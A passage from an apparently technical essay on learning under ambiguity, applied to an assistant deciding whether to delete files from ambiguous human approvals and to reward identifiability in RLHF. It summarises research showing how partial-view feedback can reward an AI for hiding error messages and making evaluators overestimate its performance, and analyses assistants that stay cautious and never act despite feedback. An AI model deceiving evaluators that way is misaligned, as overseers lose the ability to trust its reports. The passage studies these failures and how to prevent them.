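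Before any draws, the probability of black on the next draw is between 0.3 and 0.7 for both the fixed urn and the changing urns. Epstein and Schneider argue that after a black ball is drawn from each, the agent should prefer to bet on black from the fixed urn, because the draw is evidence about balls that are still there. If the agent keeps every prior, the worst-case rule values a bet on black at 0.333 for the fixed urn and 0.314 for the changing urns. For the changing urns, the worst case is that the last urn held as many black balls as the rules allow, which makes the draw weak evidence about the coin ball, and that the next urn will hold as few as possible.

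The difference is larger in the long run. Suppose 60 per cent of the draws are black. With the fixed urn, the agent learns that three of the five balls are black, and the bet is worth 0.6. With the changing urns, it concludes that the coin ball is black, so every urn holds between two and four black balls and the probability of black on the next draw is between 0.4 and 0.8. This range is 0.1 higher than before the first draw but just as wide, and further draws will not narrow it.

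### Epstein and Schneider's model

The model has four ingredients:

- a set *Θ* of parameters, the fixed features that the agent tries to learn, such as the colour of the coin ball;
- a set *M*<sub>0</sub> of priors over those parameters;
- a set *L* of likelihoods, each of which gives a probability *ℓ(s|θ)* to signal *s* when the parameter is *θ*;
- a number *α*, above 0 and at most 1, that sets how strictly the agent weeds out poor explanations of the data.

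The set of likelihoods is the new part. It covers everything that affects the signals and varies in ways the agent does not understand, such as the administrators' choices. Any likelihood in the set might govern any particular signal.

A *theory* of the data combines one prior with a sequence of likelihoods, one for each past signal. Its score is the probability it gave to the signals *s*<sub>1</sub>, …, *s<sub>t</sub>*:

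$$\text{score}(\mu_0,\ell_1,\dots,\ell_t)=\sum_\theta \mu_0(\theta)\prod_{j=1}^{t}\ell_j(s_j\mid\theta).$$

The agent screens these theories with the likelihood-ratio test from the previous section, where it was applied only to priors, and updates those that pass. It repeats the test on the whole record after every signal, so a theory it discarded earlier can return.

The result is a set *M<sub>t</sub>* of posteriors over the parameter. To form beliefs about the next signal, the agent combines every posterior in that set with every likelihood:

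$$P_t=\Big\{\sum_\theta \ell(\cdot\mid\theta)\,\mu_t(\theta)\;:\;\mu_t\in M_t,\;\ell\in L\Big\}.$$

Under this formula, the agent can look back and reject some accounts of how earlier administrators filled their urns. But it has no theory of how administrators behave, so its conclusions about earlier ones do not narrow the possibilities for the next one. The whole set *L* applies again at every step, so the ambiguity persists.

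Epstein and Schneider's main theorem describes where the process ends. Suppose that *Θ* is finite and that the proportion of each signal *s* settles at some frequency *f(s)*. Define

$$H(\theta)=\sum_s f(s)\,\max_{\ell\in L}\,\ln \ell(s\mid\theta),$$

which measures how well *θ* fits the data when the agent may pick the most helpful likelihood for each signal separately. If a single parameter *θ\** has the highest *H*, then every posterior that survives the test converges to certainty about *θ\**. (At least one prior has to give *θ\** some weight, and the priors that do so must all give it at least some fixed minimum.) Beliefs about the next signal approach the full set of likelihoods at *θ\**. The agent has then learned everything it set out to learn, and the ambiguity stays constant from there on. The value of *α* affects only how fast it gets there.

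Ambiguity can grow as the agent learns. With the changing urns, the agent initially knows that the coin ball is black with probability one half. After five draws, three of them black, an agent with *α* = 0.1 puts that probability anywhere from 0.4 to 0.8, because it can interpret the same draws in several ways.

The paper's stock-market application separates what shrinks from what does not. An investor thinks that the mean monthly return is a fixed number plus a disturbance of at most *λ̄* in either direction, which varies from month to month for reasons nobody understands. After *t* months with average return *r̄* and monthly volatility *σ*, the investor's range for the mean is

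$$\bar r\;\pm\;\left(\bar\lambda+\frac{\sigma\sqrt{-2\ln\alpha}}{\sqrt t}\right).$$

The second term in the brackets is ordinary sampling error and vanishes with time, while the first never changes.

### Overseers who approve too much

In the approval example, suppose that the people who label the assistant's proposals approve every deletion the user wants, and also approve an unknown share *m* of those she does not want. Their rejections are trustworthy, but their approvals may not be. If the user wants a share *p* of the deletions, the long-run approval rate is

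$$a=p+m(1-p),\qquad\text{so}\qquad p=\frac{a-m}{1-m}.$$

Suppose the approval rate settles at 90 per cent. Several combinations of *m* and *p* would produce it:

| Unwanted deletions approved (*m*) | Deletions wanted (*p*) | Value of deleting |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| 0.2 | 0.875 | 0.375 |
| 0.4 | 0.833 | 0.167 |
| 0.5 | 0.80 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.75 | −0.25 |

All of these combinations predict the same labels, so the assistant cannot use labels to tell them apart. If *m* may be anything up to 0.6, the assistant's estimates of *p* run from 0.75 to 0.90 even after a million labels. The lowest value of deleting is −0.25, so an assistant that uses the worst-case rule never deletes. This is one case of a wider problem, in which people who want different things give identical feedback.

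The ambiguity in this example has faded by Marinacci and Massari's definition, because every surviving combination predicts that the next label will be an approval with probability 0.9. But the assistant's payoff depends on whether the user *wants* the deletion. If a designer had instead rewarded it with +1 for each approval and −4 for each rejection, it would value deleting at 0.5 and go ahead.

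Now take a Bayesian assistant with uniform priors on both unknowns, *p* from 0 to 1 and *m* from 0 to 0.6. The labels tell it that *p* and *m* lie on the curve that gives 90 per cent approvals, but its priors have to decide where on the curve. With these priors, the posterior density of *m* is proportional to 1/(1 − *m*), and the average of *p* is

$$1-0.1\times\frac{\int_0^{0.6}(1-m)^{-2}\,dm}{\int_0^{0.6}(1-m)^{-1}\,dm}=1-0.1\times\frac{1.5}{0.916}\approx 0.84.$$

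This is above 0.8, so the Bayesian assistant deletes the files and expects to gain about 0.18 each time. It still assigns a 24 per cent chance to *p* being below 0.8, in which case the deletions do harm on average, and more labels will not lower that chance.

The Bayesian assistant's decision also depends permanently on its prior for *m*. If it had started with a uniform prior for *m* between 0.4 and 0.6, its estimate of *p* would have settled at 0.79 and it would have held back. Two Bayesian assistants with different priors can therefore watch the same overseers forever and never agree about whether to act. With clear feedback, the effects of such differences disappear as the assistants learn.

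### Ending the caution with an audit

The worst-case assistant would benefit from information about the overseers, but not from more of their labels. Suppose an audit shows that they approve at most 40 per cent of unwanted deletions. The lowest estimate of *p* is then 0.5/0.6, or about 0.83. This makes the lowest value of deleting 0.17, so the assistant acts.

In general, if *M* is the highest false-approval share the assistant considers possible, it acts in the long run when

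$$M<5a-4.$$

The right-hand side is what a deletion would be worth if every approval were genuine. At an approval rate of 90 per cent, the audit has to bring *M* below 0.5. At 95 per cent, a cap of 0.75 would be enough, so an assistant that allowed for *m* up to 0.6 would need no audit. If *M* is 1, meaning that the overseers might approve everything, the condition can never hold, so the assistant never acts.

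An audit could mix in proposals that the user is known to oppose, without telling the overseers which ones they are. If they approve 30 out of 100, a standard 95 per cent confidence interval for *m*, the rate at which they approve proposals the user opposes, runs from about 0.22 to 0.40. Even a million ordinary labels could not provide such an estimate. But the audit needs a trustworthy source for what the user opposes, and the planted proposals have to resemble the real ones. It also has to cover the overseers who produced the labels, because tightening the review process later would not reveal how many earlier approvals were careless.

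Careless approval would also weaken the case for deferring in the off-switch game, which assumes that the human allows an action only if it is worth taking.

### When hindsight fits the data too well

In the calculation above, *m* is fixed. If *m* can vary from case to case, as the administrators' choices did, the outcome depends on how the assistant revises its beliefs. Prior-by-prior updating, applied to every possible sequence of false-approval shares, again leaves a range from 0.75 to 0.90, whereas Epstein and Schneider's likelihood-ratio test leaves only 0.75.

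To see why, consider the theory that fits the labels best. It assumes that the overseers were as lax as possible (*m* = 0.6) in every case they approved, and perfectly careful (*m* = 0) in every case they rejected. This makes each label as likely as it can be for a given *p*, and the fit per label is

$$H(p)=0.9\,\ln(0.6+0.4p)+0.1\,\ln(1-p),$$

which is highest at *p* = 0.75. However low *α* is, the test eventually eliminates every other value.

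Suppose the overseers were in fact careful throughout and the user wants 90 per cent of the deletions. The assistant becomes certain, wrongly, that the figure is 75 per cent. It still declines to delete the files, but no longer because of ambiguity. It would now take the other side of the bet, which pays +4 if the deletion is unwanted and −1 if it is wanted. It would expect to gain 0.25 per bet but would lose 0.5 on average. An assistant whose estimates ranged from 75 to 90 per cent would decline both sides.

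Epstein and Schneider's own bets pay out on the next *signal*, and the set of likelihoods gives some protection for those bets. Their agent would put the probability of another approval between 0.75 and 0.90, which includes the true figure of 0.90. The set does not protect decisions that depend on the parameter itself. The same problem arises with the changing urns. If the coin ball is white and every administrator happens to put in three black balls, 60 per cent of the draws will be black, and the agent will become certain that the coin ball is black.

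*A Theory of Updating Ambiguous Information* (2020) proposes a rule that leads to the same estimate without a belief set. The rule, conditional maximum likelihood, is Bayes' rule with the likelihood of a signal replaced by the highest likelihood the signal could have had under each state. One advantage is that the final belief does not depend on the order in which independent signals arrive. But with 90 per cent approvals and *m* up to 0.6, the rule maximises the same *H* and also settles on 0.75.

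*Improving Robust Decisions with Data* (Cheng, 2026) shows how such overfitting can make an agent worse off than ignoring the data would. In one example, a streaming service is deciding how hard to promote a film. It knows that either every viewer likes the film with probability 1/3, or each viewer likes it with probability 3/5 or 1, in some unknown pattern. Aggressive promotion is worth 2 if a viewer likes the film and −1 if not, while mild promotion is worth 1/2 if the viewer likes it and 0 if not. Without data, a worst-case decision-maker promotes the film mildly, because the least favourable probability is 1/3.

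If the true probability that a viewer likes the film is 1/3, about a third of the viewers in the sample will like it. But this sample is more likely under a pattern in which each viewer who liked the film had probability 1 of liking it, and each viewer who didn't had probability 3/5, than it is under the truth. Maximum-likelihood updating therefore discards the truth, and the service switches to aggressive promotion. That is worth 0 per viewer, whereas mild promotion would have been worth 1/6. Cheng notes that Epstein and Schneider's test has the same problem.

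*Robust Data-Driven Decisions Under Model Uncertainty* (Cheng 2022), an earlier version of the paper, adds that a Bayesian can also become certain of something false in settings like this. In the approval example, a Bayesian assistant that thinks *m* is drawn afresh for each label, evenly between 0 and 0.6, will expect the draws to average 0.3 and become certain that *p* is 0.6/0.7, or about 0.86. If the overseers are always as lax as possible, *p* is only 0.75, and the assistant keeps deleting files at an average loss of 0.25.

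Cheng's remedy is to revise the set of possible data-generating processes before making the decision. A process stays in the set if the average probability it gave to an outcome is close to how often that outcome occurred. The test doesn't consider whether the process gave higher probabilities in the particular cases where the outcome occurred. By the law of large numbers, the true process almost surely passes once there is enough data. In the streaming example, the service would keep 1/3 and discard the alternatives, which all predict that at least 60 per cent of viewers will like the film.

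Cheng considers a worst-case agent choosing between one uncertain option and one with a fixed payoff, such as deleting the files or leaving them. Cheng proves that if the agent narrows its set without excluding the truth, it does at least as well on average, under the true process, as if it had ignored the data. The guarantee also holds for any set of options that all get better as the same quantity rises. It fails if some options get better while others get worse, as in a choice between recommending a film and removing it, where an accurate revision can still lead the agent to the worse choice.

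In the approval example, Cheng's rule keeps every *p* that could have produced 90 per cent approvals with an *average* false-approval share between 0 and 0.6, which again gives a range of 0.75 to 0.90. For small samples, a version of the rule starts from an ordinary confidence interval for the approval rate. With 90 approvals in 100 labels and 95 per cent confidence, *p* lies between 0.56 and 0.94. With 9,000 in 10,000, it lies between 0.73 and 0.91, close to the range that unlimited labels would give. If an audit had shown that *m* was at most 0.4, the lower end of the range would pass 0.8 after a little over a thousand labels.

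### Scores of unknown precision

Ambiguity does not always remain under Cheng's rule. Suppose the user gives each deletion of a certain type a numerical score instead of approving or rejecting it. Each score is drawn from a normal distribution centered on the true value *θ*, but the assistant does not know how carefully she scored each one. It knows only that the standard deviation of every score is between 1 and 2.

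Reshidi, Thereze and Zhang (2025), in *Asymptotic Learning with Ambiguous Information*, study an agent who learns from sources of ambiguous precision, evaluates outcomes by the worst case and updates each of its priors separately. They find that the agent never settles on one value, because in the limit each posterior is certain of a value but these values fill an interval. The estimate the agent acts on is generically wrong, and even a little ambiguity about precision can lead to large errors.

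The interval exists because a Bayesian who knows the precision of each score gives the precise ones more weight. A score with a standard deviation of 1 counts four times as much as one with a standard deviation of 2. Prior-by-prior updating considers every assignment of precision, including one in which all the high scores are precise and all the low scores are imprecise. If the true standard deviation is always 1, this assignment pushes the weighted average about 0.55 above *θ*, and the opposite assignment pushes it about 0.55 below. More scores do not eliminate the interval, because each new score can also be precise or imprecise, depending on the assignment.

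Yet the plain average of the scores converges to *θ* whatever the precisions are. Cheng uses this to show that the ambiguity comes from the updating rule. If the assistant first discards every value of *θ* that is not close to the average score, the set of remaining values shrinks towards the truth. The assignments that kept the interval open fit the data poorly, since many imprecise scores centred on the wrong value would have produced a different overall spread. Prior-by-prior updating misses this because it revises beliefs within each assignment without testing whether the assignment itself is plausible.

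The likelihood-ratio test also finds *θ* in this problem. The scores are symmetric around the truth, so no other centre fits as well, even with the most helpful choice of precisions. The three rules therefore perform differently on the two problems:

| Rule | Scores with unknown precision | 90% approvals, *m* up to 0.6 and varying |
|---|---|---|
| Prior-by-prior updating | an interval around the truth | 0.75 to 0.90 |
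| Likelihood-ratio test | the truth | 0.75, whatever the truth |
| Cheng's averages | the truth | 0.75 to 0.90 |

Cheng points out that learning from the scores succeeds because they all have the same mean. Carelessness makes a score noisier but not higher on average. But careless overseers raise the approval rate, and averaging cannot remove an error that always goes in the same direction.

### An opponent who weakens the evidence

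Another problem with the worst-case rule is that the agent ignores any signals that might be uninformative, because the least favourable assumption is that they are. Che, Li and Luo (2026), in *Learning Against Nature*, avoid this by having the agent minimise its largest possible *regret*, which is the gap between its expected performance and that of an "Oracle" who sees the same signals and knows how reliable they are. Regret is high both when the agent ignores good evidence and when it trusts noise.

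In the simplest version, a state is either 0 or 1 with equal probability. The agent sees *n* signals, each of which matches the true state with the same unknown probability, between 1/2 (pure noise) and 1 (perfectly reliable). The agent must choose in advance what to believe after every possible set of signals. An imaginary opponent, called Nature, then picks the reliability that maximises the agent's expected regret. Regret is the squared distance between the agent's belief and the Oracle's.

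With one signal, the agent should move its belief from 1/2 to 3/4, halfway between what the Oracle would believe if the signal were noise and if it were perfect. With many signals, Nature's best strategy is to randomise. It sends pure noise with a probability of about 0.52 and otherwise picks a reliability of roughly

$$\frac12+\frac{0.8}{\sqrt n}.$$

With 100 signals this is about 0.58, and with 10,000 it is about 0.508. As the number of signals grows, each one becomes weaker at exactly the rate that keeps the total evidence inconclusive. The agent's regret therefore stays above zero even with unlimited data. Che and colleagues prove that the same rate holds for any finite set of signals and a broad class of regret measures.

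The ambiguity seems permanent only because Nature chooses a less reliable source whenever the agent has more data. If the source has a fixed reliability above 1/2, the same cautious agent eventually learns the state, but slowly. Its error shrinks like *e*<sup>−*C*√*n*</sup> for some constant *C*, while the Oracle's shrinks at least as fast as *e*<sup>−*Dn*</sup>. Quadrupling the number of signals therefore quadruples the Oracle's exponent but only doubles the agent's. With large samples, the agent almost always draws weaker conclusions than the evidence supports.

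The result about fixed sources is probably more relevant to an assistant, since collecting more labels from an ordinary user does not make her less reliable. That result suggests that caution about weak evidence can delay learning without preventing it.

Che and colleagues also explain why the agent in Reshidi and colleagues' model does not learn the state. That agent can assume a different worst-case process for each possible sample, with a different precision for each signal. If it had to assume the same process for all samples, it would learn the state even though precision differed across signals. *Efficient Learning from Ambiguous Information* (Frick, Iijima and Ishii, 2023) compares updating rules by how efficiently a worst-case agent learns. According to Che and colleagues, the agent in that model eventually learns the state because every signal has at least some minimum precision.

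### Whether the lasting caution is justified

The results so far suggest that persistent ambiguity is sound if an assistant could know the true long-run frequency of every label and still not know what the user wants. For the numerical scores, those frequencies would settle what the user wants, so an assistant that remains in doubt has an inefficient updating rule. They would also settle it in Che and colleagues' model, since any fixed source better than noise gives more signals for the true state than for the false one. They would not settle it for the lenient overseers, so an assistant that reports a range of 0.75 to 0.90 is describing its evidence accurately, while one that reports a single value of 0.84, 0.86 or 0.75 has added an assumption about the overseers.

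Epstein and Seo (2014), in *De Finetti meets Ellsberg*, defend this kind of modesty as a standard for careful decision-makers, rather than as a description of people's mistakes. In one of their examples, a government must choose between building a small airport and a large one. It has data on which airlines entered similar markets, but its theory allows several outcomes in the same market and does not explain how the airlines end up at one of them. The government can learn about costs and demand from the data, but even unlimited data would not teach it how outcomes are selected, because it has no theory of selection to test. Epstein and Seo argue that it should not invent a selection rule just to get a single answer.

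They also acknowledge that no rule for updating beliefs under ambiguity is as widely accepted as Bayes' rule is for a single prior. Epstein and Schneider similarly acknowledge that the division between what the agent tries to learn and what it treats as unlearnable is an input to their model. In the approval example, the designer decides that *m* may be as high as 0.6. With a limit of 0.45, the assistant would eventually delete the files, and the designer cannot tell from the labels which limit is right. If the designer picked 0.6 for no particular reason, the assistant's permanent caution is no better justified than the Bayesian's prior.

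An accurate belief set also does not determine how cautious an assistant should be. If *p* is really 0.90, holding back for ever forgoes 0.5 per deletion. If it is 0.75, each deletion loses 0.25. The worst-case rule ignores the forgone 0.5 because leaving the files alone is worth 0 in every case. An assistant that had the same range of estimates but minimised its largest regret would compare the two figures and, if it had to choose one action or the other, delete the files.

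## Values that no amount of feedback can tell apart

As with the lenient overseers, two reward functions, which are numerical descriptions of what a user wants, may give exactly the same probability to every piece of feedback she could provide. Her feedback then fails to *identify* her reward function. More feedback of the same kind cannot help, because each label leaves the odds between the two reward functions unchanged, whereas with the strict and relaxed users every approval multiplied the odds by 1.5.

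Suppose that deleting the files is worth +1 under one reward function, *R*<sub>1</sub>, and −4 under another, *R*<sub>2</sub>, and that these are the only candidates. A Bayesian assistant that starts out 85 per cent sure of *R*<sub>1</sub> is still 85 per cent sure after a million labels, and it deletes the files for an expected gain of 0.25. One that starts out 75 per cent sure still leaves the files alone after a million labels, so the decision depends only on the prior. A worst-case assistant that starts with every prior probability of *R*<sub>1</sub> from 0.1 to 0.9 keeps all of them, values deletion at −3.5 and never deletes the files. It cannot discard any of these priors for fitting the feedback badly, because they all fit equally well.

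### When the difference is harmless

Rival reward functions do no damage if they rank every course of action in the same order. The best-known example comes from reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common way of training language models on people's judgements. An evaluator compares two trajectories, *s* and *s′*, each a complete record of what happened. In the standard model she prefers *s* with probability

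$$P(s\succ s')=\sigma\big(\beta\,(G(s)-G(s'))\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}},$$

where *G* is the return, or total reward, of a trajectory and *β* measures how consistent she is. She makes more mistakes when the two returns are close.

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) starts from a result by Skalse and others about this model. If the evaluator sees everything and *β* is known, unlimited comparisons determine every return up to a single additive constant. This is because *σ* is invertible, so each choice probability gives the difference between two returns. With *β* = 1, for instance, a 62 per cent preference means a difference of about 0.5. The unknown constant does not affect which policy is best, since it is added to every return.

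The rewards for individual steps may remain unknown even then. For example, an assistant could earn 1 for opening a folder and lose 1 for closing it. If it always closes the folders it opens, these rewards cancel out. This is a simple case of *potential shaping*, which changes returns only by a constant under the usual technical assumptions.

The constant does not affect a Bayesian's choice, but it can change the choice of a worst-case assistant that compares several reward functions. Suppose deleting is worth 1 under *R*<sub>1</sub> and −4 under *R*<sub>2</sub>, while holding back is worth 0 under both. The worst-case assistant holds back. Adding 10 to both values under *R*<sub>2</sub> makes them 6 and 10. Anyone who was sure of *R*<sub>2</sub> would still hold back, and a Bayesian's comparison does not change, because both options gain the same amount on average. But the lowest value is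 now 1 for deleting and 0 for holding back, so the worst-case assistant deletes the files. Comparisons reveal only differences in value, so the designer has to supply a common zero, such as the convention in the approval example that holding back is always worth 0. An assistant that minimises its largest regret avoids the problem, because regret is a difference between values under the same reward function.

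Error-free feedback can reveal even less. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, note that error-free preferences determine a utility function only up to an order-preserving transformation. That is enough for choosing between outcomes that are certain, but often not for choosing between gambles. A user who ranks a wanted deletion above no deletion, and no deletion above an unwanted one, gives the same ranking whether she loses 4 units of utility or 1 from an unwanted deletion. But a loss of 1 instead of 4 would lower the assistant's threshold for acting from 0.8 to 0.5. In the standard RLHF model, the evaluator's mistakes supply the missing information only because the model makes their frequency depend on the size of the stakes.

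### An evaluator who sees only the log

The ambiguity is more serious when the evaluator cannot see everything the AI did. In Lang and colleagues' model, she sees an observation *o*, such as a log, and forms a belief *B(s|o)* about which trajectory produced it. She then compares observations by the return she expects from each:

$$(\mathbf{B}G)(o)=\sum_s B(s\mid o)\,G(s).$$

Lang and colleagues assume that the designer knows her beliefs and choice rule exactly and has unlimited comparisons, so that they can find the most such feedback could reveal.

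For example, suppose the evaluator reads a log after each clean-up of the shared folder. The log shows either no change or forty deleted files. It looks the same whether the deletion was clean, removing only duplicates, or damaging, also removing some originals. No change is worth 0, a clean deletion is worth *x* and a damaging one *y*. She believes that nine in ten deletions are clean, so her comparisons reveal only the average 0.9*x* + 0.1*y*. Suppose this average is 0.5.

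| Clean deletion (*x*) | Damaging deletion (*y*) | Her average | Better way to delete |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −4 | 0.5 | check every file |
| 0.6 | −0.4 | 0.5 | check every file |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | no difference |
| 0.2 | 3.2 | 0.5 | delete in bulk |

The assistant knows whether it checked every file, which removes no originals, or deleted in bulk, which removes some. Lowering *x* by 0.1 and raising *y* by 0.9 leaves the evaluator's average unchanged, so her feedback cannot distinguish between the rows of the table, even though they imply different choices for the assistant.

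Lang and colleagues' theorem describes this gap in general. A return function *G̃* predicts the same feedback as the true one, *G*, exactly when

$$\tilde G=G+G'+c,\qquad G'\in\ker\mathbf{B}\cap\operatorname{im}\Gamma,$$

where *c* is a constant. The kernel, ker **B**, contains every change in returns that cancels out in all of the evaluator's averages. In the example, it consists of the multiples of "+1 for clean, −9 for damaging". The map *Γ* adds up the rewards of the states along each trajectory, and its image, im *Γ*, contains the return functions that some assignment of rewards to states could produce. The designer therefore learns the rewards only up to changes that the combined map, from rewards to the evaluator's expected returns, sends to zero, apart from the harmless constant.

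The second condition can remove the ambiguity. In one of Lang and colleagues' examples, an AI installs the software package NumPy, and the log shows nothing whether the installation succeeds or the AI skips it, so the evaluator cannot tell the two cases apart. But no assignment of rewards to individual states produces the change in returns that this confusion would hide, so no ambiguity remains.

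In another example, the AI installs graphics software and can suppress error messages. A successful installation looks the same to the evaluator whether or not the AI suppressed errors, so her feedback reveals only the average value of the two cases. A reward function can therefore fit her feedback perfectly while putting an arbitrarily high value on succeeding with the errors suppressed. An AI that adopted such a function would have a reason to hide errors, even though its designer had correctly modelled what the evaluator sees.

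In the folder example, suppose the assistant's belief set allows *x* to be anything from 0.2 to 1, so *y* falls from 3.2 to −4 as *x* rises. A worst-case assistant values checked deletion at 0.2, bulk deletion at −4 and holding back at 0, so it checks the files and deletes the duplicates. The ambiguity is permanent, but the assistant can still act because checked deletion has positive value under every reward function left in its belief set. If it could not check the files, it would hold back for ever.

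Once the feedback has determined the evaluator's average, a Bayesian assistant uses the average of *x* under its prior. If that prior average is 0.6, the assistant values checked deletion at 0.6 and bulk deletion at −0.4. If it is 0.45, the assistant values checked deletion at 0.45 and bulk deletion at 0.95, so it deletes in bulk. If the first row of the table is true, it loses 4 each time it does this, and the evaluator's feedback will never correct it.

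A designer could sensibly rule out the last row by requiring *y* to be no higher than *x*, on the grounds that nobody wants to lose originals. That requirement has to come from the designer's knowledge of people, because the evaluator's comparisons fit the last row as well as the first.

Ordinary RLHF ignores the problem by treating the evaluator as if she saw everything. In the folder example, it would fit her feedback perfectly with *x* and *y* both at 0.5, and the assistant would have no reason to check the files. Lang and colleagues prove a result for cases where observations depend deterministically on states. If the policy that looks best to the evaluator is not truly best, and the truly best one does not look best to her, then compared with the truly best policy, the AI makes her overestimate its performance more, gives up real value to stop her underestimating it, or does both.

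Lang and colleagues also tested a simulated evaluator in four versions of the installation examples. Ordinary RLHF found the best policy in none of them, while a version that modelled what the evaluator could see found it in three. In the fourth, the feedback left an ambiguity and the AI still hid errors. Ambiguity also remained in one of the three successes, which they attribute to luck. They propose looking for learning algorithms that act conservatively when ambiguity remains, as the worst-case rule does.

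### Modelling what the evaluator believes

Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, assume that an evaluator thinks in terms of features, since people rarely form probabilities over complete trajectories. For code, these features might be validity, simplicity, syntax errors and security vulnerabilities. The true return is the sum of the features a trajectory actually has, each multiplied by how much she values it, but her feedback is the same sum over the features she believes it has.

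Let *Λ* be the map from the values of features to true returns, *E* the map from those values to her feedback, and *V* the set of values that prior knowledge allows. (*V* has to be a linear subspace.) The remaining ambiguity is then

$$\Lambda(\ker E\cap V).$$

One can find it by taking every permitted change in her values that would leave all her feedback the same, and working out how each would alter the true returns. If none of these changes alters the true returns, Lang and Forré call the model *complete*, and her feedback determines the true return function. A sufficient condition for completeness is that the features of every possible trajectory are a linear combination of the features she believes she sees in the examples.

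In their coding example, an evaluator scores four pieces of code and misses a vulnerability in one of them. She believes that none of them is vulnerable, so her scores carry no information about how much she dislikes vulnerabilities. A return function that *rewards* vulnerabilities fits her feedback as well as the true one does. The ambiguity disappears if she also scores a fifth piece of code in which she spots a vulnerability, even though she still misses the earlier one. Suppose she gives 2 to code she thinks is merely valid and −3 to code she thinks is valid but vulnerable. A vulnerability is then worth −5 to her, and an AI that can detect the vulnerabilities she misses can apply the same figure to them.

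Prior knowledge can replace a missing example. In another case, a child called Alice rates stories, none of which she finds scary, so her ratings don't show whether she likes scary ones. If the designer knows that children value scariness and moral lessons in equal and opposite amounts, Alice's dislike of moral lessons shows how much she likes scary stories. If the designer is mistaken about this, the ambiguity still disappears, but the answer is wrong.

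All this assumes that the designer knows the evaluator's features and beliefs exactly. Lang and Forré require only that the designer's model *covers* the evaluator's. For every set of values in her model, the designer's model must contain one that produces the same true returns and the same feedback. The designer's model can use different concepts and contain many extra possibilities. They prove that a covering model leaves at least as much ambiguity as her true model, but that if the covering model is complete, any values in it that match her feedback give the correct returns.

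The trade-off appears in their example of a robot hand that should press a button on a two-by-two grid. The evaluator does not care about the scene's orientation, and she watches from below, so she cannot tell some positions from their mirror images. A model that lists every orientation separately covers her model, and it is complete if it requires mirror images to have equal rewards. Without that requirement, it still covers hers, but the ambiguity returns, because a reward of +1 in one position and −1 in its mirror image cancels out in everything she sees.

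For practical use, Lang and Forré suggest using the internal representations of a capable AI model as the features. A second version of the model would represent what the evaluator believes. It could be the same model prompted to think like a typical evaluator, a fine-tuned copy or an earlier training checkpoint. The designer would use the second version to fit the evaluator's values to her feedback, then use the first to apply them. Lang and Forré call the proposal preliminary. Its most speculative step is getting the second version to leave out what the evaluator misses, since a prompt may change what a model writes without changing what it represents internally. If the second version represented the damage that she misses in the folder example, the designer would wrongly conclude that she approves of the damage.

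### Missing preferences that look like noise

So far the user has had one true reward function, even if nobody could discover it. Benavoli and colleagues consider a person who has several and cannot always rank two options. She might value both a tidy folder and a complete record of her work. Deleting old drafts makes the folder tidier but the record less complete, and she may have no settled view about which matters more.

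Comparison data usually leave her no way to express this, because she must pick one option. In Benavoli and colleagues' model, she resolves the conflict by putting a weight *w* on one utility and 1 − *w* on the other, but the weight varies a little each time. Let *d*<sub>1</sub> and *d*<sub>2</sub> be the advantages of the first option on the two utilities, and let *w* have mean *t* and a small standard deviation *τ*. Then she picks the first option with a probability of about

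$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{t\,d_1+(1-t)\,d_2}{\tau\,|d_1-d_2|}\right),$$

where *Φ* is the cumulative normal distribution. A standard model of a person who has one utility and makes random mistakes has the same form, with a constant in place of the denominator.

Suppose deleting the drafts scores +1 for tidiness and −1 for the record, and her weight on tidiness averages 0.6 with a standard deviation of 0.1. She chooses deletion whenever the weight is above 0.5, which is about 84 per cent of the time. An assistant that assumes a single utility will conclude that she prefers deletion and that her other choices are mistakes. It will delete the drafts every time, although she never definitely preferred that.

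The lemma in Benavoli and colleagues' paper does not quite establish their conclusion that current alignment methods are flawed from the start because they force evaluators to choose. In the model, the evaluator intends to use a weight of 0.6, so an assistant that averages out the variation arrives at a compromise she might endorse. The mistake is worse if she has no intended weight and the average only reflects how she happened to resolve the choices. The lemma also does not establish how often evaluators face such options, which is an empirical question.

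Different comparisons can sometimes reveal the conflict. If an option is better by 0.2 on both utilities, its average advantage is also 0.2, but she will choose it every time. An assistant that assumes constant noise would again predict that she chooses it 84 per cent of the time. But an assistant that allows a different noise level for every pair of options can explain both results with one utility. It would need her to say directly that she cannot choose.

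Benavoli and colleagues also distinguish uncertainty in the AI from incomplete preferences in the person. To the objection that AI agents should use sets of probabilities, they reply that a Bayesian with one precise prior can learn that a person's preferences are incomplete. This matters for any test of whether caution lasts, because an assistant can stay cautious with no ambiguity left in its beliefs. It might be certain that deletion is worth +1 to the user on one standard and −1 on the other. If it acts only when both standards favour acting, it will leave the drafts alone however much feedback it receives.

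### Feedback that would settle the question

New feedback can remove these ambiguities only if the rival reward functions predict it differently.

In the folder example, the evaluator could inspect the folder itself after a few deletions. If she reveals that a clean deletion is worth 1 to her, her earlier average of 0.5 implies that a damaging one is worth −4. Lang and colleagues suggest mixing a few evaluations like this, which take more effort, with many easier ones based on partial views.

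She may not need a full view. Suppose some logs also report a suspiciously large drop in the folder's size, and that she then puts the chance of a clean deletion at 0.8 instead of 0.9. If the two kinds of log are worth 0.5 and 0 to her on average, then

$$0.9x+0.1y=0.5,\qquad 0.8x+0.2y=0,$$

and the only solution is *x* = 1 and *y* = −4. Two blurred views have identified both values, although she never knows for certain which kind of deletion she is looking at.

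The calculation depends on the designer knowing her beliefs. Lang and colleagues prove that when no ambiguity remains, sufficiently small errors in the assumed beliefs cause at most proportional errors in the inferred returns. But the constant of proportionality can be large if her beliefs after different kinds of log are nearly alike. If her belief after the second kind of log is really 0.85, that log is worth 0.25 to her, and a designer who assumes 0.8 will infer that a damaging deletion is worth −1.75 instead of −4.

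The evaluator could also question the AI about what it did. This would bring her closer to seeing everything and wouldn't require a model of her beliefs, but it needs a reliable way to find out what the AI believes and translate that into her concepts. Lang and colleagues compare this to the unsolved problem of eliciting a model's latent knowledge.

Gambles can show how much is at stake when rankings do not. The assistant could ask the user whether she would accept a batch of deletions in which a known share are unwanted. If she is indifferent when one in five is unwanted, an unwanted deletion is four times as bad for her as a wanted one is good. To detect missing preferences, the designer can add a "cannot compare" answer. Benavoli and colleagues simulated a person with two utilities who could keep both options when each option was better on one utility. From 100 such choices, their method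 recovered both utilities up to an order-preserving transformation.

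## Doubt that any of the available models is right

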